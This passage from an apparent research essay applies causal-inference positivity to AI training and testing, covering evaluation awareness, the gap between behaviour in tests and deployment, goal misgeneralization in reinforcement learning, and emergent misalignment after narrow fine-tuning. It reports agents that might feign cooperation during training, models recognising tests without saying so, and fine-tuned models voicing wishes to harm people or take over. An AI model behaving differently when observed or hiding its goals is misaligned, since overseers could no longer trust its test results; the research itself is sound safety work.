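This assumes the agent will ask for help when it should. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty, but replies that asking for help should be part of alignment training rather than a way to catch misaligned agents after deployment. An agent that is uncertain about its true objective has a reason to seek more information. But Lemma 1 also applies to this training, so an agent with a different goal could ask for help throughout training and stop once asking no longer served that goal. A separate system that blocks unsupported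 actions would not depend on the agent's cooperation, but it would have to recognise for itself when an action is unsupported.

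## Whether missing support can be detected

Refusal and feature-based guarantees both need a test for missing support. The most important gap may be hard to find because it may lie in a feature nobody records, such as whether an engineer would misjudge a piece of code.

Positivity is easier to test than most causal assumptions. Researchers can partly test it with observed data, as *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out, but those data can't show whether a hidden factor affects both treatment and outcome. Of the 79 studies covered by the review *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, 54 never mentioned positivity and only 20 reported checking it.

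### Propensities and weights

The most direct check is to count how many people of each kind received each treatment, but with many characteristics there are too many kinds to count. Analysts therefore usually check propensities, the same estimated probabilities of treatment that they use for trimming. A model, such as a logistic regression, estimates these from people's characteristics. Dataiku's *Evaluating Positivity Methods in Causal Inference* describes a common rule that flags any propensity within a small margin, such as 0.05, of 0 or 1.

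Suppose a study includes 100 women, none of whom received the drug. A model that takes sex into account will give them propensities near zero, so the rule flags them. This happens whether the violation is structural or practical, so the flag can't distinguish the two. If the model leaves out sex, women get the same propensities as otherwise similar men, and the flag doesn't appear.

Extreme weights are another warning sign. A weighted estimate counts a treated person with a propensity of 1% as a hundred people, so a few unusual people can dominate it. Analysts often summarise the problem as

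effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights).

This equals the number of people when all the weights are the same, and falls towards 1 as a single person comes to dominate.

The same calculation works for density ratios. Suppose that 10% of an agent's deployment requests involve a live server, compared with one in a thousand during training. A sample of 1,000 training episodes might contain one such episode or none:

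| Live-server episodes in the sample | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 92.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.9 |

The second sample looks much better, though it contains no information about live servers. *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Porter, 2011) describes the same reversal for treatments. As the number of treated people in a group falls from a few to none, an estimate's variance can drop while its bias grows rapidly. Extreme weights therefore reveal a practical violation only if at least one of the rare cases is in the data, and they never reveal a structural one.

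The second sample still contains one clue that support is missing. Correct density ratios should average 1 over the training data, but these average 0.9 because a tenth of deployment is missing from it. Many analysts rescale their weights to average 1, which removes this clue.

### The parametric bootstrap

Neither check shows how far a violation distorts the final answer. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, present a method for estimating this, the parametric bootstrap. It tests the analyst's estimator in an artificial world where the right answer is known:

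1. Fit one model that predicts treatment from people's characteristics, and another that predicts the outcome from their characteristics and treatment.
2. Treat both models as the truth, and calculate the treatment effect they imply.
3. Generate many artificial datasets of the original size. For each, sample people's characteristics from the real data, then draw new treatments and outcomes from the models.
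4. Apply the estimator to every artificial dataset and compare its average answer with the effect from step 2.

The difference is the estimated bias, which Porter treats as a red flag if it is at least as large as the estimator's standard error or if correcting for it would change the conclusion. The new treatments in step 3 are essential because, as Shaw (2025) points out, a simulation that copies each person's treatment along with their characteristics creates a positivity violation of its own.

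In one of Porter's simulations, the true effect was 1 and some people's probability of treatment was as low as 0.001. With samples of 1,000 people, a weighted estimate was too high by 0.54 on average. Porter ran the bootstrap on ten of the samples. The bootstrap estimated the bias at 0.42 on average and signaled a problem in all ten. Capping the weights at 40 reduced the estimate's variance from 0.69 to 0.09 but doubled the bias to 1.08. The bootstrap detected this too, estimating the bias at 1.04.

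The method is deliberately optimistic because it assumes the fitted models are right. When Porter left the main source of sparsity out of the treatment model, the estimated bias fell to 0.13, although the data were just as sparse.

The bootstrap gives a useful but low estimate of the bias from a practical violation. It may also detect a structural violation, but the size of the bias it estimates then means little. In the study with 100 untreated women, the simulation needs outcomes for treated women, and the estimated bias depends on values that the outcome model has to supply without any data.

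### A classifier as a test of overlap

To check whether training covers deployment, an analyst needs a sample of deployment inputs, though not labels for them. The analyst mixes equal numbers of training and deployment inputs, then trains a classifier to tell which is which. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that input x came from deployment, and these probabilities are accurate, then

density ratio w(x) = c(x) ÷ (1 − c(x)).

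Here is an example with 1,000 inputs from each source:

| Request | Training | Deployment | c(x) | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short task | 700 | 500 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Long task | 290 | 400 | 0.58 | 1.4 |
| Live server | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Live server with administrator rights | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | Infinite |

The best classifier labels short tasks "training" and everything else "deployment". It is right 1,200 times out of 2,000, or 60%. This overall accuracy doesn't show that the density ratio is infinite in the last row, so the analyst should also look at the individual outputs.

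Overall accuracy does put a ceiling on the gap. Let u be the share of deployment that lies outside the training support. A classifier could guess "deployment" for exactly those inputs and "training" for everything else. It would be right about every training input and a share u of the deployment inputs, giving an accuracy of (1 + u)/2. The best possible classifier does at least as well, so

u ≤ 2 × (best possible accuracy) − 1.

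A classifier accuracy of 60% gives a ceiling of 20% on the unsupported share, although the true share in the table is 1%. If 5% of an agent's deployment traffic is unsupported and the rest matches training, no classifier can score above 52.5%. An analyst could easily mistake that score for chance, but the unsupported 5% leaves the failure rate anywhere between 0.95% and 5.95%.

High accuracy does not prove that support is missing, either. If short tasks make up 90% of training and 10% of deployment, and long tasks make up the rest, a classifier can distinguish training from deployment with 90% accuracy even when training covers every task found in deployment.

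The ceiling assumes the best possible classifier, but an analyst has only the one they trained. So accuracy near chance is evidence of overlap only for the features that this classifier can use. Adding features brings back the problem that overlap shrinks as descriptions get longer, and many of the differences the classifier finds will not affect the agent's behaviour.

An agent that refuses requests outside its training support must classify each input as it arrives. Some inputs will be unlike anything in either sample the classifier was trained on, so its output for them is itself an extrapolation.

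### Real and simulated coding sessions

A developer who relies on test results also has to ask whether a classifier can tell tests from deployment. The agent itself is a convenient classifier, since any difference it can detect might influence what it does. Researchers call its ability to make this distinction "evaluation awareness."

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability while testing whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In its simulations, the tested model works as a coding assistant inside an AI company, and another language model plays the users and makes up the results of the assistant's commands. The paper doesn't discuss positivity, but one can read its realism checks as a test of overlap.

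The researchers took their real data from sessions in which the institute's staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A language model summarised the task in each session, and the researchers ran the same tasks through their simulation. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. Most models did worse than chance. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

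The ceiling formula also holds for choices between pairs. If no classifier could beat 62%, the simulation would be unable to produce at most 24% of the real sessions. The result suggests substantial overlap on ordinary tasks, at least in the features these models use when asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, but a sizeable gap is still possible.

Differences in writing style may have affected the 62% figure, because all the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model had written the simulated transcripts it judged. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) later found in *EvalDetectBench* that the identity of the model that wrote a real transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like other models considered it.

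The sabotage scenarios gave a different result. All three models that made the comparison found them more test-like than the real sessions, often because the situations were so sensitive and the stakes so high. Souly and colleagues also counted how often models mentioned, without prompting, that they might be in a test:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 Preview | 12.7% | 17.1% |
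| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These figures include passing mentions, after which the model often continued as if the situation were real. Opus 4.5 Preview voiced suspicion less than half as often as Sonnet 4.5, yet it was slightly better at recognising tests in some comparisons. A low rate of voiced suspicion is therefore weak evidence that tests resemble deployment.

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. They caution that a model with a tendency to sabotage might act on it only under conditions they did not test.

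### Tasks that exist only as tests

Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, such as fake-looking command results, from suspicion caused by the task itself. Better simulations can reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable because many of the risks the researchers test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models.

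For such tasks, the missing support is a structural violation that developers create on purpose, usually for good reasons. The more dangerous a task is, the stronger the reason to keep it out of deployment until tests suggest that the model can be trusted with it. During those tests, there are therefore no real examples to compare with the simulated ones.

It also limits what a classifier can show. A model that separates simulated sabotage scenarios from ordinary coding sessions may be detecting only the difference in tasks. A more useful test would compare simulated and real versions of the dangerous task, but the real versions don't exist. Souly and colleagues argue that if deployment later included the same mix of tasks, models would probably be just as likely to treat them as tests, so the evaluations would still be representative. That is a reasonable hope, but nobody can check it before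 the first real cases arrive.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give a name to the quantity at stake. For a given behaviour and the same set of tasks,

evaluation differential = rate in test-like contexts − rate in deployment-like contexts.

A score averaged over test-like and deployment-like contexts provably cannot reveal how much an agent's behavior differs between them. Suppose one agent behaves well every time in test-like contexts and never in deployment-like ones, while another behaves well half the time in both. Over an equal mix of contexts, both score 50%, but the gap between contexts is 100 percentage points for the first agent and zero for the second. Running the benchmark more times makes the 50% estimate more precise but does not distinguish the two agents.

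The proof is elementary, and a developer can get around the result by reporting the two rates separately. To measure them, the developer needs contexts that resemble deployment. When a task exists only as a test, Vishwarupe and colleagues classify any claim about deployment as undetermined.

Even when the differential is known, it weakens some claims more than others. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test is capable of doing so, whatever it does elsewhere. A claim that some behaviour is rare is less secure. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the acceptable limit is 10%. If the differential is −20 points, the model schemes 25% of the time in deployment, so it exceeds the limit despite passing the test.

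### Several abilities under one name

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found little basis for giving each model a single evaluation-awareness score and discounting its test results accordingly. In their experiments on 37 open-weight models, only one of 15 correlations between their measures was statistically significant. Models that were better at recognising tests were less resistant to changes in how a harmful request was framed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) also describes evaluation awareness as a collection of partly related phenomena.

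Nayan and colleagues measured how well models recognize tests using AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, where 0.5 is chance. The best of the 37 models scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. They then used prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, including real requests laid out like benchmark questions. The best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well dropped to around chance.

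These models had apparently been recognising the format of a test more than its purpose. This is not reassuring about support, because if tests and deployment differ in format, the agent can detect the difference and its behaviour could depend on it.

A model's answers may also understate what it can detect, because its network may represent the difference between tests and real use even when its answers are near chance. Nayan and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on models' internal activations. After rewording pushed the models' own answers below chance, the probes still separated tests from real use with an AUROC above 0.98. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes scored above 0.7 in all six models examined.

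A model's silence about being tested is also poor evidence that it hasn't recognized the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In one alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in only about 9% of transcripts. The 26% and 9% figures come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

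The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

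Nayan and colleagues found that models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. These results don't fit the simple explanation that models behave better when observed. If tests can be distinguished from deployment, behaviour could differ between them, but finding out whether it does requires further measurement.

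### Newer models

Newer models are generally better at recognising tests. Li and colleagues compared 12 models in September 2026 and found AUROCs from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model they tested from each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest in its family.

These scores look much worse for testers than Souly and colleagues' 62%, but the two studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared standard benchmarks with unrelated real conversations, so both the tasks and the settings gave clues, while Souly and colleagues held the tasks constant. Scores also depended on the question's wording, and choosing the best questions for each model raised its score by up to 0.08 over a fixed set. A poorly chosen question could therefore make overlap look greater than it is. Li and colleagues also drew their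 real conversations from public sources, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Developers also report that their models show awareness of being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more often than its earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 is aware of testing at significant rates and does not always say so. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced such awareness too often for the results to be reliable.

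Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes an overlap check that compares safety tests with prompts from ordinary users by how often the company's model, Beam, mentioned being tested. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Reflection acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

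In a separate set of 320 simulated audits, Reflection discarded those that a judging model flagged for signs of evaluation awareness, along with some that failed for other reasons. This is a form of trimming, so the published rates of misbehaviour describe only the scenarios that remained. If the most dangerous scenarios were also the least believable, they are the most likely to be missing.

Developers can avoid much of this by building tests from real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes simulations that take the openings of real conversations, remove identifying details, and have a new model continue them. Models show awareness of being tested about as often in these simulations as in real traffic. The method gives good coverage of what users already do, including rare requests if the developer keeps enough conversations,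 but it can't supply conversations about tasks that no deployed model has yet been allowed to perform.

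## How far rare or narrow training data settle the goal

Developers who find a gap in the training data can sometimes fill it by adding a few examples of the missing situation. The impossibility lemma applies only when two goals require the same behaviour throughout training, so in principle it stops applying once training includes one example where the goals require different behaviour. Whether a few such examples change what an agent learns is an empirical question.

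### The odds of missing a rare case

If a situation has frequency ε, a sample of m independent draws misses it with probability

(1 − ε)^m.

If a situation has a frequency of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 draws has a 37% chance of not including it, and it takes about 300,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In general, a situation with a small frequency ε takes about 3/ε draws to reach that 95% chance. A system that handles ten million requests a day would meet the 1-in-100,000 situation about a hundred times daily. If ε is zero, no sample of any size will include the situation, which is a structural violation of positivity.

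Testing can miss rare situations just as training can. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers an agent that may misbehave only in a rare situation. It proves that any estimate of the agent's deployment risk from m random tests has a worst-case expected error of at least (δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m, where ε is the chance that a test includes the situation, δ is the situation's frequency in deployment, and L is the extra loss from misbehaving.

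Even a situation that appears in training may have little influence on what the agent learns. When training maximises average reward, a policy that fails completely in one situation out of 100,000 loses only a hundred-thousandth of the available reward.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many training cases an agent needs that separate two possible goals. In the video game CoinRun, agents learn to run to the right-hand wall when the coin is always there during training. The researchers varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin from 0% to 20%, then tested each agent on levels where every coin was randomly placed. This is a dose-response test of positivity, where the dose is the share of levels that can separate "get the coin" from "go right".

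Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, or roughly 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced how often agents ran past it, and higher percentages helped more. The paper gives the failure rates only as a graph. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier write-up of the experiments, read the graph as showing that 2% cut these failures to a third. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the percentage rose, and guessed that they had learned to attempt something harder than running right but could not yet do it well.

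An agent that dies on the way to the coin has a capability failure, while one that runs competently past it seems to have a different goal. Langosco and colleagues propose distinguishing the two by asking whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by fixed rules about what to do when beside each kind of square. In a test on artificial paths through a grid, the probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was 99.99% when it led straight to the goal's former location, and 7% when it wandered at random after the starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

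Success rates alone can hide that an agent has learned the wrong goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on *CoinRun* levels with no misplaced coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, but a simple program that always moved right got it in 55.5%, because many coins lie in its path. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and lava.

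Training cases that separate the intended goal from an alternative need not resemble every situation in deployment. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent then collected coins anywhere in the level, although coins in the other 80% were outside its training support. This is good evidence that training can favour the intended goal once the simplest alternative no longer works.

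A similar change was less effective in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, agents still relied on its usual location unless the region was quite large. In smaller regions, going to the corner presumably remained a nearly adequate strategy.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

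*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share of training data that distinguishes two goals may not affect which one an agent learns. In one example, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner", and let rewards lie between 0 and 1.

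Real training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average reward is within a tolerance τ of the maximum. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses no reward in ordinary levels and at most 1 in separating levels, which make up a fraction α of training, so its average reward is at most α below the maximum. If α is no larger than τ, training may stop at this policy. By Theorem 1, training may then produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly in deployment and does badly on the right one. For example, if separating levels make up 1% of training and τ is 0.02, the mouse could ignore the cheese entirely.

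Theorem 1 extends the impossibility lemma from goals that never disagree in training to goals that rarely do. Like the lemma, it shows only what may happen.

The alternative is to train on regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward in each level. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner until ignoring it no longer pays. Theorem 2 shows what this achieves under ideal conditions:

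1. A policy that can observe the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero.
2. If training gets within τ of that minimum, the agent's regret is at most τ in every level.
3. Any mix of those levels in deployment has an average regret of at most τ.

The minimax regret result does not depend on how often a level occurs in training. Under average reward, the density ratio between deployment and training can multiply a small shortfall. If separating levels make up 1% of training and all of deployment, the ratio is 100, and a shortfall of 0.02 could grow to 2, which exceeds the whole reward. Under minimax regret, the shortfall stays at 0.02.

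Minimising regret also works better than maximising the worst-case reward. Some mazes cannot be solved, so every policy earns nothing in them. An adversary that looked for low rewards could choose only these mazes, and the agent would learn nothing about cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simple games, with separating levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of training. Ordinary training on average reward needed these shares before it reliably produced the intended behaviour:

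| Game | Intended goal | Competing goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2% of separating levels that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game. The trouble in two of these games was that separating levels contributed too little to the average, even at 10%, where the agent meets them constantly.

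Regret-based training usually needed far fewer separating levels. In the corner game, every regret-based method worked when separating levels made up 1% of the training levels. The strongest combination paired ACCEL, which keeps high-regret levels and edits them to make similar ones, with an exact calculation of the best possible reward. It worked in all three games even at 0.001%.

Developers usually can't calculate the best possible reward exactly, so the practical version of the method estimates regret by comparing the agent's recent score in a level with its highest score there so far. In the keys game, agents seldom scored well by chance in the separating levels, so the estimated regret for those levels was too low. The adversary therefore failed to select them, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

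If the sampled data contain no separating levels, an adversary that only replays past levels cannot find any. ACCEL still succeeded when its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese. Developers can therefore fill a gap in sampled data if they can construct the missing situation and reward the right behaviour in it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can reward the right behaviour, but the fallible engineer could not do so for subtly broken code.

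The theorem is weaker if the agent can't observe everything relevant, because zero regret may then be impossible. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that the adversary can keep choosing levels where regret cannot fall further, so that learning stagnates on other levels. If one level had an unavoidable regret of 0.3, training would not correct a wrong goal that caused regret of 0.2 in other levels. The paper's algorithm, ReMiDi, continues training on the remaining levels.

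### Goals that no training case separates

Agents often behave as if they had a definite goal even when their training contains no cases that distinguish between possible goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Some agents learned one target, and others learned a second after the first. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

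Nothing in training determined these choices, but they were fairly consistent. Using a single score for each object, Brown and Young could predict an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. An agent's preferences also depended on its whole training history. It still valued features of its first target after training on the second, and when the two targets shared a colour or shape, reversing the training order could substantially change its final preferences.

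Brown and Young could therefore predict much of an agent's behaviour outside its training support from how they had trained it. Their model describes an agent by a few numbers that change during training, such as how much it values each feature. Evidence like this about similar agents could justify an assumption about a new one, though theirs comes from simple mazes where they knew all the features.

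The direction of the bias may not carry over between similar experiments. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more. The training reward did not favour either choice, so neither was wrong.

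Developers can sometimes find out that two goals are possible before they know which is right. Armstrong and colleagues tested their company's own method by letting an agent explore 50 CoinRun levels with misplaced coins but no rewards. The method produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, and a human could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels, up from 59.1%. An agent that received no human answer and pursued both goals got it in 65.4%.

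One answer was enough because the method had already reduced the possibilities to two and the person could easily recognise a coin. The method also needed access to the new kind of level, though nobody had to provide rewards there.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Training a language model on one subject can change its behaviour on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (continued its training on a smaller set of examples) to write code with security flaws. When they then asked it about unrelated subjects, it sometimes expressed a willingness to harm people or a desire to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

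*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original researchers had selected for interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Models trained on secure code did not show this misalignment. It also largely disappeared when the same insecure examples were presented as material for a security course (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026).

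Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentences, three times each, and had another model score the results from 0 to 10 for alignment. Because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less aligned, they measured the difference between versions trained on insecure and secure code. The table shows how many points worse the insecure version was in two training runs:

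| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 1.0 (not significant) | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.3 (not significant) | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.3 (not significant) | 1.0 |

The other seven open models showed no effect, but GPT-4o did. The effect generally increased with model size. If that trend continues, the effect would be more of a concern in the stronger models that companies now sell, which Schreiber and Goldstein did not test.

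Training on bad advice seems to cause more misalignment than training on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes versions of GPT-4o trained on incorrect answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. All became more misaligned than the version trained on insecure code, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The researchers attribute the difference between advice and code to how they generated the advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates between 16.7% and 35% for four models and three datasets. These studies used different questions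 and scoring, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

The explanation may lie in what models learned before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations shared across four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Spreading the same number of bad examples across more subjects made the misalignment worse.

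Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Fine-tuning on code therefore seems to bring out a character that the model could already represent. Questions about dictators are outside the support of the fine-tuning data, but presumably within that of the much larger pretraining data. An analyst who checks support only for the last stage of training could miss the influence of pretraining, just as someone who knew only the second target of Brown and Young's agents would mispredict their choices.

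### Lost ability or changed conduct

Schreiber and Goldstein's examples suggest that a model's bad answers after fine-tuning are not simply due to reduced capability. One prompt began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code replied that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Both answers are fluent and make sense.

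*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that measures capability separately from misalignment and compares each model with one trained on matching harmless data. It covers eight open models and 13 datasets, and reports eight kinds of misbehaviour separately instead of giving one overall rate. Models with almost the same overall rate can differ substantially in which kinds they show.

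It is hard to infer a particular goal from the overall rate of malicious answers. A model that gives malicious answers 20% of the time and acceptable ones the other 80% does not look like it is steadily pursuing one objective. The experiments are better evidence that a model's behaviour can change widely than that it has acquired a new goal, in the sense of a utility function it maximises.

### Implications for smoothness and the intended goal

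Emergent misalignment is a difference between a model before and after fine-tuning, so it does not directly contradict a Lipschitz constant estimated for one of the two versions. But a developer who estimated the constant before fine-tuning could not safely keep using it afterwards, even for subjects absent from the fine-tuning data.

The results also cast doubt on measures of distance between texts that rely on wording or subject. The security-course examples contained the same code as the original ones but had very different effects. Code and financial advice have little in common in wording or subject, yet training on bad examples of either can cause broad misalignment. The relevant similarity may be that the assistant harms the user without admitting it. A distance measure would have to capture this, and nobody could be sure in advance that it did.

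The evidence on whether training favours the intended goal is mixed. A model trained on examples of insecure code could fit them by learning only to write insecure code or by becoming malicious in general. Most of the open models Schreiber and Goldstein tested did not consistently adopt the broader behaviour, and those that did learned the narrow skill first. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after eight of 40 training steps, before the researchers could detect any broad misalignment. Across the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping training before it appeared preserved an average of 93% of the task performance.

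Zhang and colleagues, however, tried several training schedules and found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and had better broad alignment. The two findings are compatible if runs that stop early fit the data slightly less closely. They suggest that the bias towards the narrow behaviour is real but can weaken as training continues.

These experiments are also an unusual test of the claim because the training examples rewarded bad conduct. Developers normally train on mostly good examples. Good conduct might spread just as widely, but the control models provide little support for this, since training on secure code also made some models slightly less aligned.

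Stopping early is less reassuring about rare situations. The criterion was that 720 completions showed no statistically significant decline, but a response that occurs once in a thousand completions would be absent from 720 about 49% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein also tried adversarial prompts, designed to bring out bad behaviour. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well on them as the version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B, which had passed the ordinary test, behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.
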